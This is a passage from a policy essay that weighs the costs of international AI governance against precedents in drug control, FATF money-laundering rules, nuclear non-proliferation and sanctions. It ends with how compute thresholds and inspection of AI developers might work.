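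The displacement effects are typical risk-risk trade-offs. Costa writes that when China suppressed opium in the mid-twentieth century, production moved to the Golden Triangle in South-East Asia. After Thailand also suppressed it, production moved to Myanmar. Turkey, Iran and Pakistan reduced their supply, and Afghanistan's grew. He adds that total production may fall even as it moves, so displacement reduces the benefit of a crackdown but may not cancel it. The people of the new producer country suffer the harm, though they had no part in the decision to crack down.

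A year later UNODC's *Confronting unintended consequences* (2009) called the black market the most formidable of these effects, and put the market for illicit opiates at $65 billion and for cocaine at $71 billion. These figures measure sales, so an analyst shouldn't count them as losses. The losses are the murders, the bribes and the investment that violence drives away. Prohibition discourages users by keeping drugs scarce and expensive, but the high prices also reward anyone willing to break the law. A very strict limit on AI training would also raise the profit from evading it, though secret large-scale training would need far more equipment than smuggling does.

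### The case for drug control

Costa had a serious argument for drug control. Fewer than 5% of the world's adults used an illegal drug in a given year, while about 30% used tobacco. Tobacco killed about 5 million people a year, alcohol 2 million and illegal drugs 200,000. If legalizing the illegal drugs made them as deadly as alcohol, the control regime would be saving 1.8 million lives a year. Opium production, legal and illegal, fell from about 41,600 tonnes in 1906/07 to 12,600 tonnes a century later, while the world's population more than quadrupled, so production per person fell by more than 90%.

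UNODC's 2009 report adds that prohibition protects poorer countries most. In Bolivia, which produces cocaine, a gram sold for about a tenth of the American price but still cost 3.2 days of average income, compared with 0.8 days in the United States. Cigarettes, which are legal, cost 62 cents a packet in Bolivia, and 27% of adults there smoked every day. The report argues that if cocaine were legal, companies would sell it at prices Bolivians could afford, as they do with cigarettes.

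All of this depends on the baseline. Nobody knows whether legal cocaine would spread like tobacco, and strict regulation without prohibition might keep its use well below tobacco's. Costa's comparison began in 1906/07, after opium production had soared for decades, so part of the later fall might have happened anyway. IDPC's *The 2008 World Drug Report* (2008) objected to this century-long comparison and to the quality of the office's data. In 1998 governments had promised to eliminate or significantly reduce illegal coca, cannabis and opium crops by 2008, and Costa acknowledged that they had missed the target. IDPC argued that the talk of "containment" had replaced that target with an easier one.

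Ten years later, IDPC's *Taking stock* (2018) complained that nobody had comprehensively evaluated how the past decade's drug policy had affected health, security and human rights, and that governments had little interest in a UN review. IDPC campaigns against current policy, but its complaint is hard to dismiss. When nearly every country has signed a treaty, few outsiders are left to ask whether its benefits justify its harms.

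### How rules on dirty money spread without a treaty

Governments created the second regime in response to drug profits. In 1989 G7 leaders founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in Paris, mainly to stop traffickers from passing their money through banks. Its mandate later expanded to terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction.

In its 40 recommendations, the FATF asks governments to make money laundering a crime and to require banks to check who their customers are, keep records and report suspicious payments. The recommendations aren't legally binding, yet more than 200 countries and territories have committed to them.

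Much of the pressure on countries comes from mutual evaluation. A team of officials from other countries reads a country's laws, interviews its regulators and bankers, and grades both the rules and how well they work. The FATF or one of its regional partner bodies then publishes the report. If the failings are serious and the government doesn't fix them in time, the FATF places the country on a public list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", which journalists call the grey list. The FATF also keeps a shorter list of high-risk countries and asks its members to take countermeasures against the worst of them. The FATF considered South Africa's evaluation at its June 2021 meeting (FATF, 2021) and added the country to the grey list in February 2023.

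No country is obliged to punish a grey-listed one. Banks do much of the enforcing, because customers in listed countries bring more checks and more trouble with regulators. In a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold (2021) estimated that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country is grey-listed. Countries are often listed when their institutions are getting worse, which may account for some of the fall, although Kida and Paetzold tried to allow for this.

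The FATF's rules are not binding, so it would not meet the definition of strong governance. But its costs resemble those of a strong regime, because exclusion from the banking system does harm whether or not a treaty authorises it. A voluntary AI standard would have similar costs if large markets, insurers or cloud companies refused to deal with anyone who failed to meet it.

### Closed accounts and harassed charities

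In 2021 the FATF reviewed the side effects of its own standards and published a summary, *High-Level Synopsis of the Stocktake of the Unintended Consequences*, which covers four problems.

*De-risking* means that a bank drops whole groups of customers, such as money-transfer firms or charities, instead of judging each customer's risk. A transfer firm that loses its account may close or charge migrants more to send money home, and some payments then leave the regulated system. This undermines anti-money-laundering rules, because investigators can no longer see those payments. De-risking does the most harm in small economies and conflict zones.

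*Financial exclusion* is a wider problem. About 1.7 billion adults had no basic account in 2017, for reasons that include poverty and distrust of banks, and identity checks can add to the barriers. The FATF's reviewers trace part of this to the wording of its standards. The standards require extra checks where risk is high but only permit simpler ones where risk is low, so a cautious regulator or bank applies the full checks to everyone. The drug convention has the same imbalance, because it imposed duties to prevent misuse and to supply patients but set procedures only for preventing misuse.

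The review also found that some governments used "FATF compliance" as a reason to cut charities off from funds, subject them to intrusive supervision or force them to dissolve, some by mistake and others deliberately. The rules also affected the rights of people accused of financing terrorism, for example through vague offences or asset freezes that were hard to challenge. The review acknowledges that most evaluation reports didn't analyse such abuses, even where credible sources had widely reported them. Grading governments on their controls, and seldom on the harm those controls do, gives them a reason to be too strict.

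The FATF's reviewers put much of the blame on misapplication of the rules. They concluded that concerns about profit, not the rules on money laundering, were the main cause of de-risking, although high compliance costs can make small customers less profitable. They may be right, but they admit that the data are unclear, and the FATF was judging itself. Even if misapplication is to blame, a forecast of the regime's costs should include it when the incentives make it predictable.

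The FATF was also slow to recognize the side effects of its rules. It adopted its recommendation on charities in 2001 and narrowed it in 2016, but had not systematically studied the effects on legal rights before the 2021 review. In 2023 it revised the recommendation again, according to FATF's *Mitigating Unintended Consequences*, and in 2025 it changed its standards so that governments should allow and encourage simpler checks where risk is low. RUSI's *Good Intentions*, a commentary from a British security think tank published during the review, was therefore too pessimistic in predicting that the findings would point to reforms the FATF would be unwilling to make. It is still unclear whether banks will reopen the accounts.

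### What the rules on money achieve

Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) gives the harshest estimate of the regime's value. It estimates that the rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and that compliance costs are more than 100 times the criminal money recovered.

Recovered money is a poor measure of the rules' benefit, because the rules are also meant to deter crime and to leave records that help convict people. As an invented example, banks might spend $300 billion a year on compliance while the authorities recover $3 billion, a ratio of a hundred to one. If the rules also prevent $200 billion of crime, the ratio of cost to benefit falls to about 1.5 to one. Nobody knows how much crime the rules deter, and the amount could be close to zero.

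Estimates of the cost could be too high or too low. Figures for compliance spending often come from surveys of banks, which would like lighter rules, or from companies that sell compliance software. Some of this spending would also happen without regulation, because banks would still check some customers to protect themselves from fraud. But bank spending leaves out migrants who pay more to send money home and charities that close. Credit unions have complained about the burden on small lenders, as WOCCU's *FATF Identifies Lack of Proportionality as Barrier to Financial Inclusion* (2021) shows. Their trade association has an interest in saying so, but a fixed compliance cost does weigh more heavily on a small institution.

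Supporters can fairly argue that without common standards, launderers would move their money to whichever country had the weakest checks, so a government acting alone would lose business and stop little crime. The same argument supports international rules on AI. It shows why governments need to coordinate if they regulate at all, but not that the level of regulation they have chosen is worth its cost.

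### Why two bad cases do not give a rate

Both regimes did serious harm that their founders neglected, and the harm lasted for decades before anyone in charge examined it closely. These cases are weak evidence that a strong AI regime would do the same, because researchers tend to write about regimes that went wrong, and these two are well known partly for their side effects.

Suppose the world has 100 international regimes and 10 of them cause serious unexpected harm. If scholars write case histories of 8 of those 10 but only 9 of the other 90, then 8 of the 17 published histories, or 47%, describe a harmful regime. A reader who estimated the risk from those 17 histories would put it at nearly five times the true 10%.

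Political scientists call this *selecting on the dependent variable*, which means choosing cases by their outcome. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Barbara Geddes (1990) showed how misleading it can be. Several scholars had studied fast-growing economies such as South Korea and Taiwan, noticed that their governments repressed trade unions, and concluded that repression helped growth. When Geddes added the slower-growing developing countries, the relationship largely disappeared.

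The two cases aren't independent either, so they count for less than two separate pieces of evidence. Many of the same governments built both regimes, and they built the money-laundering regime partly to deal with profits that drug control had made possible.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because a regime attracts critical histories only after somebody has noticed the harm. A historian who relied on UNODC's account in 2008 would have recorded medical supply as one of drug control's successes. Some regimes that now look harmless may have undiscovered costs, so even a survey of every regime would undercount the failures.

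To estimate how often harm occurs, a researcher would have to list all the regimes that license or monitor something with good and bad uses, choose a random sample, and look equally hard for harm in each. Even then, there might be too few regimes for a reliable estimate.

Case histories can test general claims about how institutions behave. The Single Convention shows that writing a benefit into a treaty isn't enough to protect it, and the FATF shows that standards without legal force can still shut people out of the banking system. The Montreal Protocol phased out CFCs with only a small measured loss to patients, so such harm isn't inevitable.

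## Case history: controlling nuclear technology

Advocates of strong AI governance cite nuclear control more often than any other precedent, and several proposals would copy its inspection agency. It appeals to them because no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and only nine countries have one. Choosing a precedent for its success makes the costs of control easy to understate, whereas drug control attracts historians because of its side effects, which makes its costs easy to overstate. A fair account of nuclear control therefore requires a closer search for costs.

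### The plan of 1946

The first proposal went much further than any system of nuclear control that exists today. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States at the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mines to reactors. Countries that broke the rules would face swift punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its own bombs only after the controls were working.

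Soviet diplomats wanted the opposite order, banning the bomb and destroying existing ones first and setting up controls later. The American order would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors while only the United States had the bomb, while the Soviet order would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check on the others. The Soviet government also refused to give up its veto, because the United States and its friends had a majority at the UN.

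The commission approved the plan by ten votes to none in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it failed in the Security Council. Some historians attribute the failure to Baruch's hard line on the veto. Others think Stalin would have rejected any plan, which seems more likely, since his scientists were already working on a bomb and tested one in 1949.

Nobody knows what the authority would have cost. It would have given one organisation a worldwide monopoly on nuclear power. But the alternative was the arms race, which Bostrom estimates cost well over $10 trillion.

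### What the treaty and the agency do

Governments settled for much less. They founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 to spread peaceful uses of nuclear technology and to check that nobody diverted it to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons, but they promise to negotiate disarmament. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection, in return for access to civilian technology.

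Inspectors mostly check a government's declaration of how much nuclear material it has and where. They count, weigh and sample the material, seal containers and install cameras. Their benchmark for highly enriched uranium is 25 kilograms of the isotope U-235, roughly what a first bomb would require. The agency can also demand access at short notice (UN News, 2025). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and inspectors visit only particular facilities there. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

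If a country's nuclear material doesn't match its records, the 35-nation board of the International Atomic Energy Agency can report the country to the UN Security Council. The agency can impose almost no penalties itself, and the five states with a veto in the council are the same five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons.

The IAEA's regular budget is a little over €400 million a year, less than the price of one large warship, and more than a third of it goes to inspection. As with the drug treaties, the budget is a poor measure of the regime's full cost.

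### How much credit the treaty deserves

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There were about seven in 1975, counting Israel, which has never admitted to having nuclear weapons, and India, which had tested a device the year before. Supporters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty usually count the difference as its main benefit.

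The treaty can't have caused all of that difference. Kennedy had expected ten nuclear powers by 1970. At the start of that year there were five declared ones and probably Israel, and the treaty hadn't taken effect yet. Kennedy was also arguing for a ban on nuclear tests when he made the forecast that serves as the baseline, so he had a reason to quote an alarming number.

Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke (2007) found in *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme, but that the treaty hadn't deterred proliferation in the world as a whole. The difference between members and non-members may reflect the selection problem that von Stein raised about the IMF, because governments that don't want a bomb sign readily. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) estimated how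 much each government wanted nuclear weapons and controlled for it. Membership was still associated with a substantially lower chance of pursuing a bomb. Their result depends on how well a statistical model can infer what a government privately wants, but it is the best evidence that the treaty itself had an effect.

Other scholars give more credit to American power. Nicholas Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argued that since the 1970s the threat of American sanctions has kept states that depend on the United States from starting programmes. The sanctions actually imposed mostly fail, because they fall on the few governments that the threat did not deter. Washington also used South Korea's and Taiwan's dependence on American protection to press them to abandon secret weapons work in the 1970s. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2017), in *Nuclear Politics*,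 emphasise security, arguing that a state with a reliable ally has little need for a bomb and that a weak state without such an ally risks being attacked if it tries to build one.

These explanations overlap. American officials could invoke the treaty when they pressured Taiwan, and agency inspectors helped expose its nuclear activities. It seems reasonable to give the treaty some of the credit, probably less than half, though nobody can give a percentage. Even a small share could matter a great deal if having one fewer nuclear-armed state lowers the chance of nuclear war.

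### Iraq: the inspectors were right

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and throughout the 1980s inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited its declared sites and found nothing wrong. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors with much stronger powers discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. The earlier inspections had missed it because they checked only declared material. Governments responded in 1997 with an optional agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

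Intrusive inspections worked in Iraq. Inspectors dismantled the country's nuclear programme during the 1990s, left in 1998 and returned in November 2002. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that his staff had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and Britain invaded two weeks later, and their own search teams later confirmed his finding. According to *Counting the dead and making the dead count*, the British government had justified the war largely on the basis of falsely alleged weapons.

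Estimates of the deaths that followed vary widely. *Public health, conflict and human rights* describes how critics attacked the sampling of a 2006 survey that estimated about 650,000 deaths. A larger survey by the Iraqi government and the World Health Organization estimated about 151,000 violent deaths over a similar period.

It is hard to say how much of the harm from the 2003 invasion of Iraq should be attributed to nuclear control. The Security Council never authorised the invasion, and the inspectors wanted more time, so the control regime's own procedures favoured peace. But the invading governments argued that Iraq had breached disarmament resolutions going back to 1991. Without those resolutions they would have needed a different case for war, though they might well have found one. The invasion also shows that an international agency's findings can be accurate and still fail to restrain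 a powerful state that has decided not to believe them.

### The children who did not die

A famous estimate of how many children died because of the sanctions on Iraq was wrong. The UN imposed the sanctions in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and decided after the Gulf War that it would lift them only if Iraq destroyed its weapons of mass destruction. Before the sanctions, Iraq had imported about 70% of its food. As reports of hunger spread, researchers tried to count the children who were dying.

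| Survey | Who ran it | Deaths under age five per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|
| 1991, national | Outside researchers | 43 before 1991; 128 in January–August 1991 |
| 1995, Baghdad | UN food agency, with Iraqi government field staff | 33 before sanctions; about 245 after |
| 1999, centre and south | Unicef, with Iraqi government field staff | 56 in 1984–89; 131 in 1994–99 |
| 2004, 2006 and 2011, national | UN agencies, after the fall of Saddam Hussein | About 40 in 1995–2000 |

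The figures come from *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017). Unicef's director said in 1999 that 500,000 fewer children would have died in 1991–98 if mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s. The survey looked solid because it covered 24,000 households in the area under government control and an independent panel found no problems with it.

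Three later surveys found no such rise, only a slight increase around 1991 at most. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that Saddam Hussein's government rigged the 1999 data to get the sanctions lifted. Doubts had arisen earlier, when interviewers with foreign supervisors revisited Baghdad families from the 1995 survey. They couldn't confirm many of the reported deaths, and some had been miscarriages or stillbirths.

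The later surveys have weaknesses too. Mothers under-report deaths from long ago, and the organisers of the 2004 survey doubted its low numbers so much that they interviewed every household again. But all three surveys roughly agree, and Iraq's new rulers had no obvious reason to make Saddam's record look better. Even before these surveys, not everyone accepted the high figures. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* contrasts an estimate of 380,000 to 480,000 excess child deaths for 1991–98 with another of no more than 68,000 for 1991–96.

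Opponents used the false number to warn against the 2003 invasion. Tony Blair used it in 2010 to defend the invasion, telling an official inquiry that child mortality had fallen from 130 per 1,000 to 40 because Saddam was gone. The UN had revised its own series in 2009, but the correction got almost no publicity.

This doesn't mean the sanctions were harmless. Dyson and Cetorelli accept that they greatly reduced Iraq's ability to import food and medicine, though rationing and smuggling limited the harm. Critics of enforcement were right about how sanctions caused harm but overestimated how much, and the interviewers had been supplied by the Iraqi government, which stood to gain from a high estimate. The UN drug office made the opposite error in 2008, when it assessed itself and left out a real cost.

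### Sanctions in general

One bad survey doesn't settle what sanctions usually do. *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, 2025, The Lancet Global Health) is the most ambitious attempt to find out. It compares death rates in the same country with and without sanctions, across 152 countries from 1971 to 2021, after allowing for income, war, schooling and worldwide trends. It also reweights the countries that weren't under sanctions to resemble those that were on measured characteristics.

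Sanctions of any kind were associated with a rise in mortality of about 9% (8.4 log points) among children under five and about 2% (2.4 log points) among people aged 60 to 80. The rise was absent in the three years before sanctions and grew the longer they lasted, as one would expect if sanctions were the cause. Rodríguez and colleagues estimate that unilateral sanctions (those imposed by the United States or the European Union without the UN) caused about 564,000 deaths a year over the past decade, with a margin of error from 368,000 to 761,000. This is similar to some estimates of all deaths from war, including civilians.

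There are several reasons for caution. Governments impose sanctions on countries that are already in trouble, and no set of controls can rule out that this trouble caused the deaths. To address this, the researchers also used UN voting patterns as a stand-in for the political distance that makes sanctions more likely. That method gives an infant mortality effect of about 34 log points, four times the main estimate. Either it captures unusually harsh cases or political distance affects death rates in some other way, which would undermine the check. The Center for Economic and Policy Research, an American think tank, funded the work, and Rodríguez directs a non-profit called Oil for Venezuela and has been an expert witness in litigation involving Venezuela. The falsified Iraqi data probably don't matter much here, because the UN had already revised its figures.

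The result on UN sanctions is the interesting one for international AI governance. The study found no statistically significant effect on mortality in any age group, but this isn't evidence that UN sanctions are safe. For children under five, the estimate is 0.2 log points, with a standard error that implies a range of roughly 11 log points either way, so the true effect could be larger than the 6.9 log points found for unilateral sanctions. By contrast, an earlier study associated UN sanctions with a loss of 1.2 to 1.4 years of life expectancy.

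The 564,000 figure also covers deaths from sanctions imposed for every purpose, including those related to wars, human rights and democracy. Nobody has worked out how many of those deaths resulted from nuclear control, and it would be a mistake to attribute all of them to it.

Iran has lived under heavy sanctions for a long time, mostly over its nuclear programme, yet its national life expectancy shows no break that coincides with them. This is according to *Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm*, a 2026 letter by the public health researcher Reza Majdzadeh. He reports that a 20-year study of 28 indicators found repeated pressure on the supply and price of medicines but no stable signal in many major mortality outcomes. He thinks the harm may be hidden or delayed, and has developed a tool for the World Health Organization to detect it sooner. It is also possible that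 a middle-income country with a working health system absorbs much of the shock.

### Iran: from finding to air strike

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit uranium enrichment to 3.67% and accept close inspection in exchange for sanctions relief. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, and Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

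On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found that Iran had breached its inspection agreement by failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material. Nineteen of the 35 members voted in favour, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site, DW reported.

Israel attacked the next day, and the United States joined in. The 12-day war killed more than 1,000 people in Iran by the Iranian government's count. The board's finding was about missing cooperation, and Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said on 18 June that it had no grounds to claim a systematic effort to build a weapon (LaPresse's *We do not believe Tehran was trying to develop a nuclear weapon* (2025)). Israel's foreign ministry welcomed the resolution, but Israel did not use it to justify the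 attack, according to Al Jazeera's *Why Iran conflict has raised new questions about IAEA’s credibility*. A military operation on that scale takes far longer than a day to plan, so the vote can hardly have caused the attack and at most made it easier to defend.

What followed is worth telling in order, because each round of pressure left the inspectors with less access:

- After the strikes, Iran stopped letting inspectors into the bombed sites.
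- On 28 September 2025 the UN's earlier sanctions on Iran came back into force.
- In November 2025 the board passed another resolution, and Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections (Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).
- On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked again. A ceasefire followed on 8 April and a memorandum on ending the war on 18 June, but the 60 days set aside for a nuclear deal ran out in August without one (Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026)).
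- In September 2026 the board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

By November 2026 the agency could no longer conclude that Iran hadn't diverted nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*, reported that the strikes had destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working in June 2025, but that the near-weapons-grade uranium was still unaccounted for. Inspectors had visited only one site that quarter, an undamaged power station. The agency had also noticed regular traffic at the tunnels where Iran probably stores the uranium. President Trump said on 12 November that he didn't need a deal.

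The war also hurt bystanders. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil, and the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports that Trump admitted the war had raised costs in the United States.

The case for the strikes is that Iran had no civilian need for 60% uranium and now has far fewer working centrifuges. The case against them is that the world can no longer find a stockpile it could previously measure. Neither case can be settled until someone finds the uranium. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, says his country built its sites underground because of the threat of attack (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)). He has an interest in saying so, but any government facing that threat would have an incentive to build underground.

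Inspection isn't responsible for every attack on a nuclear programme. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 while the reactor was under International Atomic Energy Agency inspection, so some states will use force whatever the inspectors report. Without inspectors, governments would have to guess about each other's programmes and might attack more often.

### Power stations nobody built

Nuclear control could also have caused deaths by holding back a clean source of electricity. *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, by Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen (2013), estimated that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths between 1971 and 2009. Kharecha and Hansen assumed that almost all of the electricity reactors generated in that period would otherwise have come from coal, and multiplied it by the number of deaths that air pollution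 causes per unit of electricity. On the figures they used, coal kills nearly 29 people per terawatt-hour and nuclear power fewer than 0.1.

The death rates come from European studies, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that countries would otherwise have burned coal. If they would have burned gas instead, the total would be about a tenth as large, because gas kills far fewer people. Critics led by Benjamin Sovacool objected that the comparison should have included efficiency and renewable energy. That objection is stronger for the future than for the 1970s.

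People received this benefit, but estimating what a larger nuclear industry would have added requires a bolder guess. *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates* (Lang, 2017) estimates that up to 9.5 million deaths could have been avoided by 2015 if costs had kept falling and construction had kept accelerating as they did before the 1970s. Few technologies keep their early growth rate for 40 years, so this is best read as an upper limit.

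Japan offers firmer evidence. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, its reactors closed one after another and imported fossil fuels replaced them, raising electricity prices by as much as 38% in some regions. In *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (2021), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi compared regions and found that where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated 1,280 extra deaths in 21 large cities between 2011 and 2014. Those cities hold 28% of the population, so the national figure would be about 4,600 if everyone else reacted in the same way.

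An earlier projection put eventual cancer deaths from the radiation at about 130. The evacuation did much more harm, and officials link more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima prefecture to it. Whether the shutdown killed more people than the accident depends on whether the evacuation deaths are counted as part of the accident. The figure of 1,280 leaves out illness from the extra fossil fuel, so it probably understates the shutdown's total harm.

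Local and national politicians closed Japan's reactors in response to a frightened public, and a new Japanese regulator then set tougher conditions for reopening them. No international body ordered the closures. Belgium and Austria have the same treaty obligations, but Belgium got about half its electricity from reactors for decades, while Austrians voted in 1978 not to switch on the one reactor they had built. If the treaty were the main obstacle to nuclear power, the two countries would look more alike.

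International control did block some nuclear power directly. India tested its 1974 device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and the main exporting countries responded by setting up a group to restrict nuclear sales. India later struggled to get enough uranium, and around 2008 its reactors were running at roughly half their capacity of about 4 gigawatts. Running them at 80% would have produced some 10 terawatt-hours more a year. If coal filled the gap, Kharecha and Hansen's rate gives around 300 deaths a year. This is a rough estimate, and Indian coal plants may well be deadlier than the European ones on which the rate is based. The exporters lifted the restriction in 2008, but Indian nuclear power did not expand rapidly afterwards, which suggests that cost and domestic politics mattered more than the restriction.

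The treaty may even have increased the supply of nuclear power, because exporters would have been much more reluctant to sell reactors without inspectors to check what buyers did with them. National regulators, high construction costs and public fear account for most of the forgone benefit, and international control for only a small part. But public fear of reactors partly grew out of fear of bombs, so the two fears can't be separated completely.

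### Where the analogy with AI holds

Advanced chips are to frontier AI roughly what uranium is to nuclear technology. Training a large model takes many of them, few companies can make them, and inspectors could in principle count them, as they count nuclear material. In both fields, civilian and military uses share the same equipment, and the countries that got there first want to keep their advantage. The 1946 dispute over sequence would also return, because the leader would want controls in place before it gave anything up, and its rivals would want it to give something up first.

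Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager conclude in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024) that non-proliferation, combined with norms on use, is the only multilateral arrangement with a strong record for powerful military technology. They found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of such a technology when it had no ready substitute. The NPT let the five leading states keep their weapons, and the IAEA's intrusive monitoring has applied mostly to regional powers. A treaty that limited American and Chinese laboratories would have to restrict development by the major powers, which the nuclear regime has never managed.

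Secrecy is also a bigger obstacle to inspection for AI than for nuclear weapons. Inspectors can count shells in a magazine without making them less useful, but a cyber weapon loses most of its value once an outsider has seen it. Inspectors who account for every chip could also still miss a stolen model, because a trained model can be copied for almost nothing, while each bomb needs its own uranium.

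The costs of an AI treaty would also arise differently. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe nuclear weapons as a deep but narrow technology, which transformed war and little else, and expect advanced AI to be both deep and broad. The NPT could forbid bombs and promote reactors. This works because bomb material can be distinguished well enough from reactor fuel. A cap on AI training would stop useful models along with dangerous ones. The AI treaty would then directly cause the loss of benefits, whereas national governments caused most of that loss in the nuclear case.

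Enforcement is the most worrying difference between controlling nuclear technology and controlling AI. Outside powers bombed Iraq and Iran, neither of which had nuclear weapons, but no one has bombed North Korea since it built its own. The states most likely to breach a frontier AI treaty are those with the leading laboratories, the United States and China, and both have large nuclear arsenals. The Security Council could not punish either of them, and if one used force to punish the other, it could start the kind of war that nuclear control exists to prevent.

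## Estimates of what controls on AI would cost

Physics determines how much uranium a bomb needs, so nuclear inspectors still look for roughly the same quantities as they did decades ago. But the computation needed to train an AI model of a given ability falls every year as developers find more efficient methods. Inspectors who start by watching a few dozen data centres might have to watch thousands of ordinary offices within a few years. The speed of that change affects the cost of an AI treaty more than the first inspectors' salaries do.

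### What inspectors would need to see

Regulators like to set thresholds by computation because they can count it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Gupta and Reddie (2026) point out in *The LLM Mirage* that the order cited biological weapons and cyber attacks as its reasons but set a threshold that measures neither. President Trump revoked the order in 2025, but Belfield and others have kept the number in their proposals.

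An international rule of this kind would start by requiring data centre owners to report how many advanced chips they have, where the chips are and who rents them. Competitors would pay well for that information. So would a hostile army, because a data centre that serves a defence ministry is a target in a war.

Inspectors would then have to check the reports. Counting chips doesn't show whether a company is training a model, because the same chips can also run a finished model for customers. Records of power use and network traffic help distinguish the two uses and reveal fairly little else. Examining the code and the trained model would show how the chips were used, but these are the company's most valuable secrets, and anyone who copied the model would have stolen it. Inspecting servers that run models for the public could also expose users' private conversations, including those about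 illnesses and lawsuits.

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a partial remedy. Chips would occasionally save snapshots of the model they were training, and the developer would later prove to inspectors that its declared training run produced them. The design aims to keep models and data confidential, but no rival governments have yet relied on anything like it.

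Limits on training would require companies to get approval in advance. The campaign group PauseAI wants every UN member to sign a treaty creating an agency like the IAEA to grant such approvals. The agency's staff would learn from each application what a company planned to build, perhaps months before its rivals knew.

Enforcement can also be blunt. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*. Anthropic noted that the vulnerability at issue could already be reproduced in rival systems, so the order may have had most of the drawbacks and little of the benefit.

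Limits on research would be the most intrusive, because people can develop ideas without a data centre. The MIRI treaty includes such limits, and its co-author Aaron Scher has acknowledged that it is hard to tell benign AI work from dangerous work, according to a summary of his talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025). Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also proposed a legal "speed limit" on AI systems that build their successors. Inspectors could check such a limit only by examining a laboratory's daily work.

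| Measure | Trade secrets exposed | Military information exposed | Personal data exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre reports | Capacity, expansion plans, customers | Location and size of sites that serve armed forces | Little, unless individuals rent chips |
| Inspection | Code and possibly the model itself | What defence systems compute | Users' conversations, personal details in training data |
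| Limits on training | Plans for future models | Plans for military models | Little |
| Limits on research | Unpublished methods | Classified research | Researchers' messages and contacts |

### How fast a threshold would have to fall

Suppose a treaty covers every training run of at least C operations, and the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of g each year. If training a model with that capability takes C operations today, it will take C/gᵗ in t years, so the threshold must fall to C/gᵗ to keep covering such models.

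Suppose the run requires C = 10²⁶ operations and each chip sustains 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about half the rated speed of Nvidia's H100. The run then takes 2 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, so finishing it in three months (about 7.9 million seconds) requires about 25,000 chips. Few organisations own that many, and a building that holds them uses as much electricity as a small town.

The value of g is hard to estimate, but several estimates are near 3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that the computation needed halves every eight months (a factor of 2.8 a year), a guess of about 4 by Amodei, and an academic estimate of about 3.

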